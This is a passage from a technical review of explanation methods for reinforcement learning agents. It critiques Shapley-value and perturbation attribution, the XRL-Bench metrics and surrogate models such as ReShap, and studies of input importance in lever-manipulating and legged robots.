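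In Lunar Lander, zero means something different for each input. *ReShap* describes a lander at a height of 1.374 with a vertical velocity of −0.580, an angular velocity of −0.050 and both leg signals at 0. Setting the vertical velocity to zero makes the craft appear to hover, which could easily change the policy's choice of engine. Setting a leg signal to zero in flight changes nothing, even if the policy uses the signal, because it is already zero.

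AIM and AUM therefore measure importance relative to an all-zero state, which favors attribution methods that use the same baseline. Huber and colleagues found a similar bias on Atari screens, where maps made with black squares did best when the test also used black. Xiong and colleagues kept each method's default settings but did not list the baselines, so it is unclear which methods benefited. Repeating the tests with typical readings from each game instead of zeros would show how much the ranking depends on using zeros.

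### A blur along a list

Xiong and colleagues describe perturbation saliency as applying a Gaussian blur to the inputs, but don't explain how they adapted it to a list of numbers. If they blurred along the list, they mixed unrelated readings, as in the valve example.

In *ReShap*'s example, the vertical velocity of −0.580 stands between a horizontal velocity of 0.557 and an angle of −0.014. A simple blur that gives half the weight to the middle reading and a quarter to each neighbour would replace −0.580 with

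$$0.25 \times 0.557 + 0.5 \times (-0.580) + 0.25 \times (-0.014) \approx -0.154$$

The craft would appear to fall at about a quarter of its real speed. If the horizontal velocity had been −0.557 instead, the blurred value would have been −0.433. The size of the change, and therefore the importance score, would depend on an unrelated reading.

Xiong and colleagues conclude from the poor results that perturbation methods need a firmer theoretical foundation. Their experiment doesn't establish this for numerical inputs in general, because none of the seven methods resets one reading at a time to a typical value. They also suggest that SARFA and perturbation saliency did badly because both measure changes across all actions, while PGI and PGU measure changes only in the chosen one. Greydanus and colleagues' perturbation saliency score does measure changes across all actions, but SARFA was designed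 to avoid that problem.

### The better of two rankings

Many of the methods produce negative scores, so "most important" can mean either the largest score or the largest absolute score. Xiong and colleagues computed every measure both ways and reported the better result.

Ranking scores by size or by signed value can change AIM a lot. In the first Cart Pole example, ranking by size gave an AIM of 0.25. Ranking the same scores by signed value puts the angle first, then position, angular velocity and cart velocity. The remaining totals are then −0.2, −0.4, −0.3 and 0, so the agent pushes left every time and AIM falls to 0, which makes the scores look perfect.

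The improvement makes sense because the signed ranking starts by removing the inputs that favoured the chosen action. Both rankings are reasonable, but they measure different things, so an analyst has to pick one before using the scores. SARFA and perturbation saliency produce only positive scores, which makes the two rankings identical for them and gave them one chance to do well instead of the two that the other methods had.

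### What stability does not measure

The RIS results have a similar problem with baselines. Suppose a reading rises by 5%, from 0.20 to 0.21, in a policy that gives it a constant weight. With a baseline of zero, its attribution also rises by 5%, so the ratio of the two changes is 1. With a baseline of 0.19, the attribution doubles and the ratio is 20, even though the policy is equally smooth in both cases.

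In Cart Pole, where readings stay close to zero, RIS ranges from 13.7 for integrated gradients to 54.7 for perturbation saliency. In the basketball game, all seven methods score between 1.0 and 1.9. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) also notes the criticism that current ways of comparing attributions can give low robustness scores because they unfairly penalise changes.

A method that gave every input the same score in every state would be useless, but it would have a perfect RIS of 0. If a small change in the state makes the agent switch engines, a good explanation of its action may also have to change abruptly.

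### Explaining an imitator

TabularSHAP uses only states and the actions the agent took in them, not the internals of the agent's network. It trains decision trees to predict the actions from the states, then applies TreeSHAP, an algorithm that computes Shapley values efficiently for tree models. Saulières reports that Sequeira and Gervasio also computed SHAP values through a tree model.

TabularSHAP's main advantage is speed. In the basketball game, it took 0.003 seconds per state, while GradientSHAP and TabularLIME took around 10 seconds. The 0.003 seconds presumably excludes the time to train the trees. TabularSHAP also works from recordings alone, so it can be used when the network isn't available. NetEase has used it to investigate odd behaviour by game bots, as a later section describes.

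The scores describe the trees and may not hold for the network. If two inputs carry the same information, the trees may use one while the network uses the other, and both would still choose the same actions. For the flight-routing agent, for example, a tree could rely on the distance to the target while the network relied on the $y$ coordinate, and we couldn't tell from recordings of ordinary flights.

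The masking tests appear to run on the original agent, because the evaluation function in the software for Fuxi AI Lab's *XRL-Bench* receives the game environment, the recorded states and actions, and the scores, but not the trees. If so, an AIM of 0.116 on Lunar Lander means that zeroing the inputs the trees relied on usually changed the agent's own action. This is good evidence that the trees captured some of what the agent's actions depend on. However, *XRL-Bench* doesn't report how often the trees agree with the agent, which is the first thing to check before using them to explain it.

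### SILVER and ReShap

Some methods go further and replace the agent with a substitute simple enough to read. Li, Siddique and Cao proposed one of these, SILVER, in 2025. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) describes how SILVER works and extends it to more than two actions.

SILVER computes the Shapley values of the inputs in many states and clusters the states by these values, with one cluster per action. For each pair of clusters, it finds a state whose Shapley values are about equally far from both centres and treats it as a point on the boundary between the two actions. It then fits a linear formula to these boundary states. The original version infers the actions from the clusters, while Qian and Zhao query the agent's policy for its action in each boundary state.

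This leaves very little data. Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions, which form 36 pairs, so the stand-in has to learn the policy from 36 states. Qian and Zhao measured fidelity as the share of states in which the stand-in and the agent choose the same action. One stand-in for a Ms. Pac-Man agent reached 82.9% fidelity but played badly. A stand-in for a Road Runner agent reached only 54.7% but scored higher than the agent.

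In *ReShap*, Qian and Zhao, now with Pengfei Guo, dropped the boundary points and trained the stand-ins on all the states that the agent visits. SHAP no longer plays any part in building the stand-in and serves only to describe the agent's use of its inputs. They tested three kinds of stand-in on Lunar Lander agents trained with three algorithms. These are the stand-ins' returns as percentages of the original agents' returns:

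| Agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

Linear regression fails because it treats the action's number as a quantity. The left engine is 1, the main engine is 2 and the right engine is 3, so if the agent fires left and right equally often in similar states, the regression predicts the average, 2, which is the main engine. Its weights are also a poor guide to which inputs influence the agent. SHAP ranked vertical velocity as the most influential input for all three agents, but the linear model fitted to the DQN gives it a weight of only −0.03, compared with −1.19 for height.

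The DQN's other two stand-ins show that higher agreement with the agent doesn't guarantee higher return. The decision tree chose the agent's action in 78.0% of states but earned less than half the agent's return, while logistic regression agreed in 73.0% of states and earned almost twice the agent's return. Firing the wrong engine just before touchdown can cause a crash, while many earlier mistakes are easy to correct, but a measure of agreement counts them all equally. *ReShap* therefore treats return as the main measure. Return is a sensible measure for choosing a replacement controller, but not for choosing an explanation, because a stand-in that lands better than the agent is acting differently from it.

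XRL-Bench's fidelity measures also assess only single decisions. According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025), researchers commonly remove the inputs an explanation marks as critical and check whether the agent's performance drops substantially. Running the agent through whole games with those inputs masked would show which of the resulting changes in its actions had consequences.

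*ReShap* also compares linear stand-ins built by both methods on Cart Pole, where they balanced the pole about equally well. For the PPO agent, SILVER's formula gives the pole's angle and angular velocity equal weights, while *ReShap*'s formula gives them weights of 38.7 and 5.94, so the angle counts 6.5 times as much. The two formulas therefore give different explanations of how the agent balances the pole. One way to test which is more accurate would be to find states where they produce opposite pushes and check which way the agent pushes.

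## A lever-moving robot: inputs that depend on one another

Most of the methods so far change some readings and keep the rest fixed, although the readings of one machine are usually physically linked. In *Robotic Lever Manipulation using Hindsight Experience Replay and Shapley Additive Explanations*, Remman and Lekkas (2021) suspected that ignoring these links had distorted their scores for a robot arm that turns a lever to a requested angle.

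The robot's policy had 20 inputs, including the angles and velocities of the arm's joints, the lever's current and desired angles, and the distances from the end-effector to the lever's base. The researchers trained the policy in two simulators and ran it on a real arm. They then used DeepSHAP to explain its actions in one real episode, with four other episodes as background data. The two lever angles scored highest, followed by the horizontal and vertical distances. The joint angles scored surprisingly low, even though three of the policy's four outputs move those joints.

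The real arm and lever stood on the same wooden plate, so the joint angles determined the distances. Suppose the joint angles put the gripper 5 cm from the lever. If SHAP keeps those angles but takes the distance from a background state, the network may receive a distance of 20 cm. The real arm could not be in that state, but SHAP still uses the network's response to it when calculating the scores.

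### Three ways to fill in a hidden reading

Let $x_S$ be the current values of the known inputs in a set $S$, and $X_{\bar S}$ the hidden inputs. There are three common ways to average the output over the hidden values:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Marginal:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]\\
\text{Conditional:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\big]\\
\text{Causal:}\quad & \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big]
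\end{aligned}$$

In each case, $v(S)$ is this average minus the average output when nothing is known.

Marginal draws take the hidden readings from recorded states without regard to the known ones. KernelSHAP works this way, so it can combine joint angles that put the arm in one place with a distance that puts it in another. Conditional draws use only values that occur together with the known readings, so the joint angles and the distance have to match, whichever of them is known.

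*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes et al., 2020) introduced the causal version. The symbol $do$, from Judea Pearl's work on causality, means that somebody sets the known quantities instead of observing them. The hidden quantities then change only if they are effects of the ones that were set. Turning a joint moves the gripper, so if the joint angles are set, the hidden distance has to match them. But sliding the lever closer changes the distance without turning any joint, so if the distance is set, the hidden joint angles come from their overall distribution.

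The names vary between papers. Many authors call marginal values "interventional" or "off-manifold", and conditional values "observational" or "on-manifold". *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2025) uses "on-manifold" for marginal draws in its abstract and for conditional draws in its definitions. It also notes that conditional draws are hard to model when there are many inputs.

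### Two sensors that always agree

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example with two inputs that are always equal. In a robot version, a gripper touches the lever half the time, and its two contact sensors both read 1 when it does and 0 when it doesn't. The policy reads only the first sensor and outputs that reading. When both sensors read 1, the output is 1, which is 1/2 above its average, and this difference is the amount to divide between the sensors.

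| Known inputs | $v(S)$, marginal | $v(S)$, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| First sensor | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Second sensor | 0 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1/2 | 1/2 |

With marginal draws, revealing the first sensor always adds 1/2 and revealing the second adds nothing, so their Shapley values are 1/2 and 0. With conditional draws, whichever sensor is revealed first adds 1/2, because its reading determines the other's, and the sensor revealed second adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each sensor a Shapley value of 1/4.

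Marginal values show which inputs the network uses. Unplugging the second sensor won't change the policy's behavior, as its score of 0 suggests. Conditional values instead show which inputs carry information about the output. The second sensor deserves credit in that sense, because someone who can see only that sensor can still predict every action.

Causal values depend on why the sensors agree:

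| Why they agree | First sensor | Second sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Contact triggers both | 1/2 | 0 |
| The first drives the second | 1/2 | 0 |
| The second drives the first | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Each drives the other | 1/4 | 1/4 |

In the first two rows, setting the second sensor's reading doesn't affect the first sensor's, so the second sensor gets no credit. In the third row, setting the second reading changes the first, which changes the output. Heskes and colleagues call this an indirect effect, as opposed to the direct effect of an input that the model itself uses. Marginal values include only direct effects.

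Heskes and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts bicycle rentals from the season and the weather. It predicted 6,117 rentals for a day in October and 6,241 for one in December, both at about 13 °C. Marginal values attributed both predictions mainly to the temperature. Causal values also attributed them to the season, because 13 °C is cool for October but warm for December. This is closer to how people explain events, but the analyst must know which inputs influence which others.

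### The dispute over hidden inputs

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP using conditional distributions, but KernelSHAP samples from marginal distributions as a shortcut. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warned that this shortcut can give very wrong explanations when inputs are dependent, even for a linear model, and extended KernelSHAP to handle such inputs.

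Janzing and colleagues defend the shortcut and argue that the definition is wrong. They distinguish a quantity in the world from the number entered into the program. The entered numbers cause the output, and anyone can change one of them without changing the others, even when the quantities in the world depend on one another. They conclude that marginal draws are the correct way to study the program, and that giving credit to a sensor the policy never reads is an error.

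They also tested both kinds of value on linear models, and the marginal values were much closer to the reference scores. But the reference scores came from the formula for a linear model's marginal Shapley values, so the experiments illustrate their argument without adding independent evidence for it.

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) defends conditional values. Its main objection to marginal values is that they rely on a network's outputs for combinations of inputs it was never trained on, and those outputs may be meaningless. Two networks can also give the same outputs on all real data but get different marginal scores, much as the flight-routing agent's derivatives with respect to a no-fly zone that never moved could differ.

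They showed this with a network that predicts from census data whether a person earns over $50,000. They trained it further with a penalty for responding to changes in the input for sex. The altered network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of people, but the marginal score for sex fell to zero. The conditional scores of the two networks remained similar.

Someone who favours marginal values can reply that zero is correct, because the altered network ignores that input. But this wouldn't help an auditor who wants to know whether the predictions still depend on sex through other inputs, such as occupation, and who would count that as using sex too.

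Frye and colleagues' other main experiment is harder to dismiss. They generated 10,000 data points with 20 inputs each. In 99% of the points, every input was a noisy copy of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the outliers, the first five inputs copied the opposite value. A model learned to detect the outliers perfectly, so a correct explanation should give those five inputs the highest scores. Marginal values failed for about a quarter of the outliers when the noise was lowest and two-thirds when it was highest. Conditional values failed far less often. Calculating marginal values mixes inputs from different points, which created new outliers and distorted the scores.

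Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two "a catch-22". They agree that marginal values depend on how a model behaves on unfamiliar inputs, and cite models built to discriminate on real data but look fair in KernelSHAP explanations. But they object that conditional scores can change when an analyst adds a redundant input.

In the valve controller at $T = 10$, $P = 5$, either reading alone opens the valve fully, so temperature and pressure get 1/2 each. Suppose we add a second pressure gauge that always agrees with the first, and that hidden readings sit at their targets unless a known reading determines them. Whichever of the three inputs is revealed first opens the valve, so each gets 1/3. Temperature's share drops from 1/2 to 1/3 and pressure's total rises to 2/3, although the valve behaves as before. With marginal draws, a second gauge that the policy doesn't read would get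 0 and the other scores would stay the same.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values are a poor general measure of importance. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues reply that marginal and conditional Shapley values are both meaningful when used for the right purpose. They describe marginal values as "true to the model" and conditional values as "true to the data".

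To illustrate the first purpose, Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict whether borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's inputs by importance and set the top ones to their averages. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking. This is expected because the model was linear in its log odds and a marginal score measures the effect of setting an input to its average.

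For the second purpose, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. A linear model that used few genes often gave weight to only one gene in a correlated group. Conditional values spread credit across the group and recovered more of the 40 genes. But Chen and colleagues achieved much the same by training a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes and then using marginal values. This took seconds, compared with six hours for part of the conditional computation.

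Chen and colleagues' distinction resolves much of the dispute, and they recommend marginal values for most cases where the aim is to explain the model itself. Sarpong and Commey similarly recommend marginal values for debugging and conditional ones for predictive importance. The distinction doesn't resolve Frye and colleagues' objection that marginal values are unreliable if a network behaves erratically on mixed readings.

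Both versions are still in use. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of common SHAP software use marginal draws by default, while the shapr package offers conditional ones. In reinforcement learning, *ReShap* and *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) use conditional draws from the states an agent visits, as a later section explains.

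### Causal scores for the lever

In *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*, Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021) returned to the arm with causal Shapley values, which they call causal SHAP. They reduced the policy to eight inputs: three joint angles, the opening of the gripper, the horizontal and vertical distances to the lever, and the lever's current and target angles. Three of the policy's four actions move the shoulder, elbow and wrist, and the fourth opens or closes the gripper. The reward is −1 at every step until the arm brings the lever within 0.025 radians (about 1.4 degrees) of the target.

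They recorded 15 episodes on the real arm, chose three moments from two of them and used the other 13 as background data. For the causal scores, they assumed this order of influence:

1. The target angle
2. The three joint angles
3. The gripper opening and the two distances
4. The lever's current angle

They treated inputs in the same group as influencing one another.

In the pushing event, the arm pushed the lever with its gripper closed. KernelSHAP gave more credit to the two distances, while causal SHAP gave more to the joint angles. Both methods ranked the gripper opening as least important for moving the joints.

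At the grasping event, when the gripper took hold of the lever, Causal SHAP again generally gave more credit to the joint angles and less to the distances than KernelSHAP did. The exceptions were one joint angle that scored about the same with both methods and another that scored higher with KernelSHAP for the wrist action. Causal SHAP also ranked the lever's current angle lowest overall, which Remman and colleagues found curious because the arm needs the lever's position to grasp it. They think the angle's credit went to inputs earlier in the causal order.

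The difference was clearest in the pulling event, just after the grasp. With KernelSHAP, the two distances accounted for over half the total score for the shoulder, elbow and gripper actions. Causal SHAP again gave more weight to the joint angles.

Remman and colleagues prefer the causal scores because these better match the intuition that a controller needs joint positions to move the joints. Agreement with intuition was their only test. The argument also doesn't establish that this network uses the joint angles, because the distances contain much of the same information about the arm's position.

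### How the assumed order moves credit

The shift towards the joint angles results largely from the assumed order. *RelShap* (2026) gives the example of a weighted sum of two inputs in which the first determines the second. Accounting for this dependence moves half of the second input's marginal score to the first.

Suppose that a simpler arm has one joint angle and one distance, each of which determines the other, and that their marginal scores are 0.1 and 0.6. The same policy in the same state then gives four different divisions:

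| Draws | Joint angle | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Conditional | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Causal, angle influences distance | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Causal, distance influences angle | 0.05 | 0.65 |

The joint angle ranks first in the third row because half of the distance's 0.6 has moved to it. That ranking is reasonable if the question is what would happen if somebody turned the joint, since the distance would change too. But it doesn't show that KernelSHAP underestimated how much the network uses the joint angles.

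Remman and colleagues acknowledge two faults in their ordering of the inputs. They consider the target angle independent of the other inputs, but the software required a place for it, so they put it first and relied on the data to show that it had no indirect effects. The target angle's scores were similar with both methods in all three events, which suggests that it had none. The order also implies that the joint angles influence the gripper opening, which isn't necessarily true.

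A single order also can't describe influences that run in both directions over time. Before the grasp, the lever stands at a random starting angle and the policy has to move the arm to it, so the joint angles depend on the lever's angle rather than the reverse. This may be why the lever scored so low in the grasping event, because the assumed order passed some of the lever's credit to joints that had not yet moved it. The target isn't fully independent either, because the policy turns the lever towards it, and by the end of a successful episode the two angles nearly match.

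The draws may also have been inaccurate. Heskes and colleagues' software assumes that the inputs follow a multivariate normal distribution, which can represent only linear relations between them. If Remman and colleagues kept this assumption when they adapted the software, some draws would still have paired joint angles with a gripper position that those angles could not produce, because the position depends on the sines and cosines of the angles.

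*Causal SHAP* (2025), a different method with the same name, learns the causal relations from data, so the analyst doesn't have to guess a causal order and risk getting it wrong. But recordings of a running controller reflect both the mechanics of the arm and the effects of the policy, and an algorithm would have to separate the two.

KernelSHAP's impossible states may have been less of a problem here than they seem. Remman and Lekkas moved the lever's base between episodes in the simulators, and the later study refers to the same training procedure. If the later study also moved the base, its network was trained on the same joint angles with many different distances. A combination of angles and distances that is impossible on the wooden plate can then match another lever position that the network had learned to handle.

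An experimenter could test both kinds of score on the real arm. To find out which readings the network relies on, they could add an error to the joint angles equivalent to 1 cm at the gripper, then add a 1 cm error to the distances instead, and compare the changes in the commands. To test the causal scores, they could turn a joint by hand and let every sensor measure the arm's new position.

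## A four-legged robot: testing importance scores by retraining

Remman and colleagues checked the lever arm's scores only against intuition. In *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023) used a more demanding check on a simulated four-legged robot. They scored the inputs of trained policies, then trained some new policies on only the high-scoring inputs and others on only the low-scoring ones. If the scores identify the information the robot needs, it should move about as well with policies trained on the high-scoring inputs as with the originals, and fail with those trained on the low-scoring inputs.

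The robot was an A1, which has three joints in each leg. It learned three skills: balance recovery (getting up after lying on its back), trotting (moving diagonally opposite legs together) and bounding (moving the front legs together, then the rear legs). The policy set a target position for each of the 12 joints, using nine kinds of feedback:

| Kind of input | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Position of the body | 3 |
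| Gravity vector (which way is down, seen from the body) | 3 |
| Linear velocity of the body | 3 |
| Angular velocity of the body | 3 |
| Joint positions | 12 |
| Joint velocities | 12 |
| Joint torques | 12 |
| Foot positions | 12 |
| Foot contact | 4 |

For trotting and bounding, the policy also received a clock signal, $(\sin 2\pi\varphi, \cos 2\pi\varphi)$, where $\varphi$ runs from 0 to 1 during each stride. Yu and colleagues left the clock out of their main ranking and scored it separately.

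### From attributions to percentages

Yu and colleagues used integrated gradients with a baseline of zero for every input and 25 steps along the line to the current state. With 64 inputs and 12 joint commands, this produces 768 attributions at each moment. To get one percentage for each of the nine kinds of input, they took absolute values, applied a threshold at the mean, averaged over the whole movement and divided by the total for all kinds.

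Each operation discards information. Suppose four inputs contribute 6, −3.5, 2 and −0.5 degrees to one joint's command. These add up to 4 degrees, the difference between the current command and the baseline command. Their absolute values add up to 12 degrees, which doesn't correspond to any change in the command. Taking absolute values also removes the information that the second and fourth inputs pushed the joint the other way.

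The mean of the absolute values is 3, so the two smallest contributions no longer count. This removes clutter, but it penalises information spread over many inputs. If one joint position contributes 30 and each of the 12 torques contributes 3, the mean is about 5.1, so all the torques drop out even though together they contribute 36.

Averaging over time gives low scores to inputs that matter only briefly. An input with 40% of the importance during a tenth of the stride, and none otherwise, ends up with 4%. Yu and colleagues' plots over time show how much the scores can change within one movement. During balance recovery, the gravity vector scored highest while the robot rolled over, and the joint positions scored highest while it stood up. In trotting and bounding, the highest score alternated between joint positions and linear velocity within each stride.

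### What a baseline of zero does to a leg

A baseline of zero inflates the attributions of readings that stay far from zero. Suppose a knee angle varies between 1.6 and 2.0 radians during a stride and has a constant weight of 1. Its attribution is then always at least 1.6, although only the variation of 0.4 carries information about the stride. The gravity vector has a similar advantage because it can change direction but always has the same nonzero length, so no robot on Earth could be in the baseline state.

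Foot contact has the opposite problem. Yu and colleagues first used a smooth signal for whether each foot was touching the ground, then the contact force as a fraction of body weight, and foot contact was equally unimportant in both versions. But the contact force of a foot in the air is already 0, like the leg signals in Lunar Lander, so it scores 0 even if the policy uses it.

Some of their explanations for individual joints may also describe the baseline instead of the policy. In trotting, the joints that swing the rear legs forwards and backwards scored highly. Yu and colleagues say these joints are more important because they move through a larger range, since the rear legs do more to propel the robot. But a larger range can raise a joint's score even if the network gives every joint the same weight.

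### New policies with fewer inputs

Joint positions, the gravity vector, linear velocity and angular velocity together accounted for about 80% of the importance. These four kinds of input remained the most important in trotting and bounding when the robot moved at 1, 2 or 5 strides per second, and when it learned on ground made of blocks up to 3 cm high. The ranking is therefore unlikely to be due to one gait speed or floor, but any bias from the baseline would have affected every test.

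The retrained policies provide a separate test. Over five measures and ten test scenarios, the average performance of policies with only the important inputs was close to that of policies with all nine kinds. Policies with only the five less important kinds did much worse at trotting and bounding:

| Compared with all nine kinds | Balance recovery | Trotting | Bounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important inputs: overall performance | 94.7% | 99.1% | 93.7% |
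| Less important inputs: forward velocity | – | 11.7% | 5.9% |
| Less important inputs: heading accuracy | – | 57.3% | 57.3% |

Yu and colleagues also trained the robot to pace and gallop with only the important inputs, which is good evidence that these inputs are enough for a range of gaits. The result is useful to engineers because a real robot can't measure its body's position and velocity as easily as a simulator can, so leaving out inputs that a policy doesn't need removes sources of error.

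The test is weaker evidence that the scores ranked the inputs correctly. There are 126 ways to choose four of the nine kinds of input, and some of the other sets might have worked equally well. Comparing this set with randomly chosen ones would show how much the scores improved the selection.

### Two changes at once

The policies with only the important inputs also began training from poses chosen for the skill, while those with all nine kinds of feedback began from random poses. Each chosen pose specified the body's height, its tilt and the joint positions, and the poses for a gait matched its pattern of feet on the ground. Starting from useful poses could make learning easier and hide some of the harm from removing inputs.

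These invented performance scores show how:

| | Random starting poses | Chosen starting poses |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 80 | 95 |
| Important inputs only | 60 | 79 |

Removing the missing inputs lowers performance by 20 points with random poses and 16 points with chosen ones, although comparing 79 with 80 would make those inputs seem almost irrelevant. Yu and colleagues also plotted learning curves for policies with the important inputs and random poses, which helps to separate the effect of the inputs from that of the poses. The 94.7%, 99.1% and 93.7% in the main comparison still include both effects.

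Chance also affects training, so two runs with the same settings can produce policies of different quality. The error bars in the main comparison don't capture this because they show variation between the ten test scenarios. *Investigating the Impact of Observation Space Design Choices* (2025), on agents that inspect objects in space, describes a more careful procedure. It changes the inputs while keeping all the training settings the same, and repeats the training with 10 random seeds.

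### What a policy uses and what a new one needs

Importance scores describe one trained policy. Retraining tests whether a new policy can learn the task without certain inputs, and its results can differ from the scores.

The valve controller has two matching pressure gauges, and its policy uses only the first. Disconnecting that gauge would ruin this controller, but a new controller trained without it would learn to use the other, so the first gauge is not needed even though the policy uses it. Low scores can also mislead. If the network gave each gauge half the weight, both might score low, but a controller without either gauge would have no pressure reading.

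In balance recovery, for example, one policy trained only on the supposedly irrelevant inputs got the robot up about as well as the others, although training succeeded much less often. The high-scoring inputs made the skill easier to learn but were not necessary.

A likely reason is that foot positions and joint positions describe the same legs. If the foot positions are measured relative to the body, a network can compute the joint angles from them. Joint positions could then score highly, and foot positions poorly, only because the original network learned to use joint positions. This is the problem of dependent inputs from the previous section. Retraining shows when one input can replace another, but it doesn't remove the problem.

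### The clock and the feet

When Yu and colleagues scored the clock alongside the feedback, it received 28% of the importance in trotting and 38% in bounding, more than any of the nine kinds of feedback. If the feedback scores kept the same proportions, the four important kinds held only about 58% of the total in trotting and 50% in bounding. Some of the clock's score may come from the baseline, because the clock's two numbers form a vector of length 1, so they are never both near zero.

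The clock's importance peaked twice per stride, around the times when feet touched or left the ground. Yu and colleagues conclude that the clock regulates the timing of these contacts. This also means that the clock and the contact sensors carry much of the same information. On a flat floor with a fixed stride time, a trained policy can use the clock to determine which feet should be on the ground, so the contact sensors add little.

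The low score for foot contact therefore doesn't show that a robot can do without information about its feet. A policy without the clock might rely heavily on foot contact, although Yu and colleagues say the robot then fails to learn a cyclic gait. The clock would also stop matching foot contact if a foot landed early on a stone. The ranking didn't change on the blocks, but they were at most 3 cm high.

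Foot sensors can be more valuable when a policy has fewer other inputs. *Ground contact and reaction force sensing for linear policy control* (2025) compares three sets of inputs for a four-legged robot whose commands are weighted sums of its sensor readings. With only inertial sensors, which measure the body's orientation and motion, the reward tended to fall during training. When on-off contact signals were added, the reward oscillated without improving. Only the policy that also received the contact forces improved steadily.

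### Removing one input at a time

Yu and colleagues removed whole groups of inputs, so their results don't show which kind in a group mattered. Gagné-Labelle, Atanassov and Havoutis (2025), in *Acrobotics*, removed one kind of input at a time from a policy for ANYmal, a larger four-legged robot, on a simulated obstacle course. For each test, they set the input to zero throughout training. The network was never trained on any other value, so the zero couldn't distort its output the way masking an input after training can.

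| Input removed | Runs completed | Course score |
|---|---|---|
| None (range for 90% of policies) | At least 87.3% | 0.73–0.97 |
| Joint positions | 0% | 0.00 |
| Linear velocity | 9.8% | 0.06 |
| Previous action | 18.7% | 0.12 |
| Roll and pitch | 75.3% | 0.75 |
| Joint velocities | 76.9% | 0.60 |
| Angular velocity | 82.1% | 0.85 |
| Foot contact | 86.0% | 0.64 |
| Ten earlier sets of readings | 88.2% | 0.80 |

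The course score starts at 1 and loses points for trips, failed obstacles and deviations from the expected time. The normal range comes from only four policies, so scores slightly outside it mean little.

Joint positions and linear velocity were essential, which agrees with Yu and colleagues' scores. Angular velocity and orientation (roll and pitch) mattered much less. This may be partly because the policy has a record of earlier readings, and successive measurements of the body's tilt also show how fast it is turning. Removing foot contact barely changed the number of completed runs but lowered the course score.

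The previous action (the last command sent to the joints) was the third most important input, but Yu and colleagues' list doesn't include it. An importance score can only rank the inputs the designer has provided, so no analysis of the A1 policies could have revealed that this one was missing.

All these policies trained for 5,000 iterations, compared with 20,000 for the fully trained version. Without joint positions, the robot couldn't learn the course in that time (0% completion). More training, or another way of supplying the same information, might have changed this result.

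### Walking without an orientation sensor

In *Blind Dexterity*, Bhatt, Kaidanov and colleagues (2026) removed three of the four kinds of input that Yu and colleagues call most important. They trained a two-legged Unitree G1 robot to walk, and none of its walking policies received the body's linear velocity. Some also lacked the gravity vector and the angular velocity, which both come from an inertial sensor.

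| Inputs besides joint positions and velocities | Survival | Velocity error |
|---|---|---|
| Inertial readings and previous action | 96.1% | 0.337 m/s |
| Previous action | 90.4% | 0.387 m/s |
| Neither | 89.1% | 0.441 m/s |

These are simulation results, averaged over five training runs. The policy without inertial readings followed the commanded velocity less accurately and survived less often. It also walked on the real robot and recovered from pushes.

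The policy can recover some of the missing information because the robot's joints behave roughly like springs. A motor pulls its joint towards the commanded position, and the gap between that position and the measured one indicates the load on the joint. A policy that receives its previous action, which is the last set of commands, can therefore estimate the load on each leg and infer how the body is tilting. Bhatt and colleagues trained a separate network to estimate the missing orientation and velocities from the same inputs as the policy. Its error rose from 0.21 with the inertial readings to 0.33 without them, and to 0.41 when the previous action was also removed.

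A policy that has an inertial sensor may still rely on it heavily, and a sudden sensor failure could make the robot fall. Testing the current controller with the sensor disconnected shows whether it can survive such a failure. Retraining is useful earlier, when deciding whether to fit the sensor at all.

### Shuffling information in a trained policy

A trained policy still needs an input value when one of its sensors is disconnected. *SENSE-STEP* (2026) replaced the inertial and foot-force readings of a soft-bodied four-legged robot with random noise, and locomotion performance fell significantly. But unless a policy has learned to ignore the noise, it reacts to the false readings as well as losing the true ones, and both can slow the robot.

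Heyrman, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding*, avoided unrealistic values by shuffling real ones. Their policies imitate the movements of people and dogs. Each policy has two encoders, networks that summarise the recent movement to be copied. One uses wavelets, which describe rhythms at several time scales, and the other has no built-in structure. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations in parallel and, at every step, shuffled one encoder's output among the simulations. The policy then received a realistic summary, but usually of the wrong movement.

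They measured the average error in the joint positions, in radians:

| Encoder outputs shuffled | Humanoid | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2035 | 0.1047 |
| Unstructured | 0.2225 | 0.1087 |
| Wavelet | 0.2036 | 0.1466 |
| Both | 0.2224 | 0.1526 |

Because there are only two encoders, these four results are enough to compute exact Shapley values. For the four-legged robot, an intact wavelet encoder reduces the error by 0.0419 if the other encoder is also intact, and by 0.0439 if it isn't. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.0429. The same calculation gives 0.0050 for the unstructured encoder, and the two values add up to the total difference of 0.0479. These values divide up a change in the robot's performance over whole movements, whereas the crane's SHAP scores divide up a change in one command.

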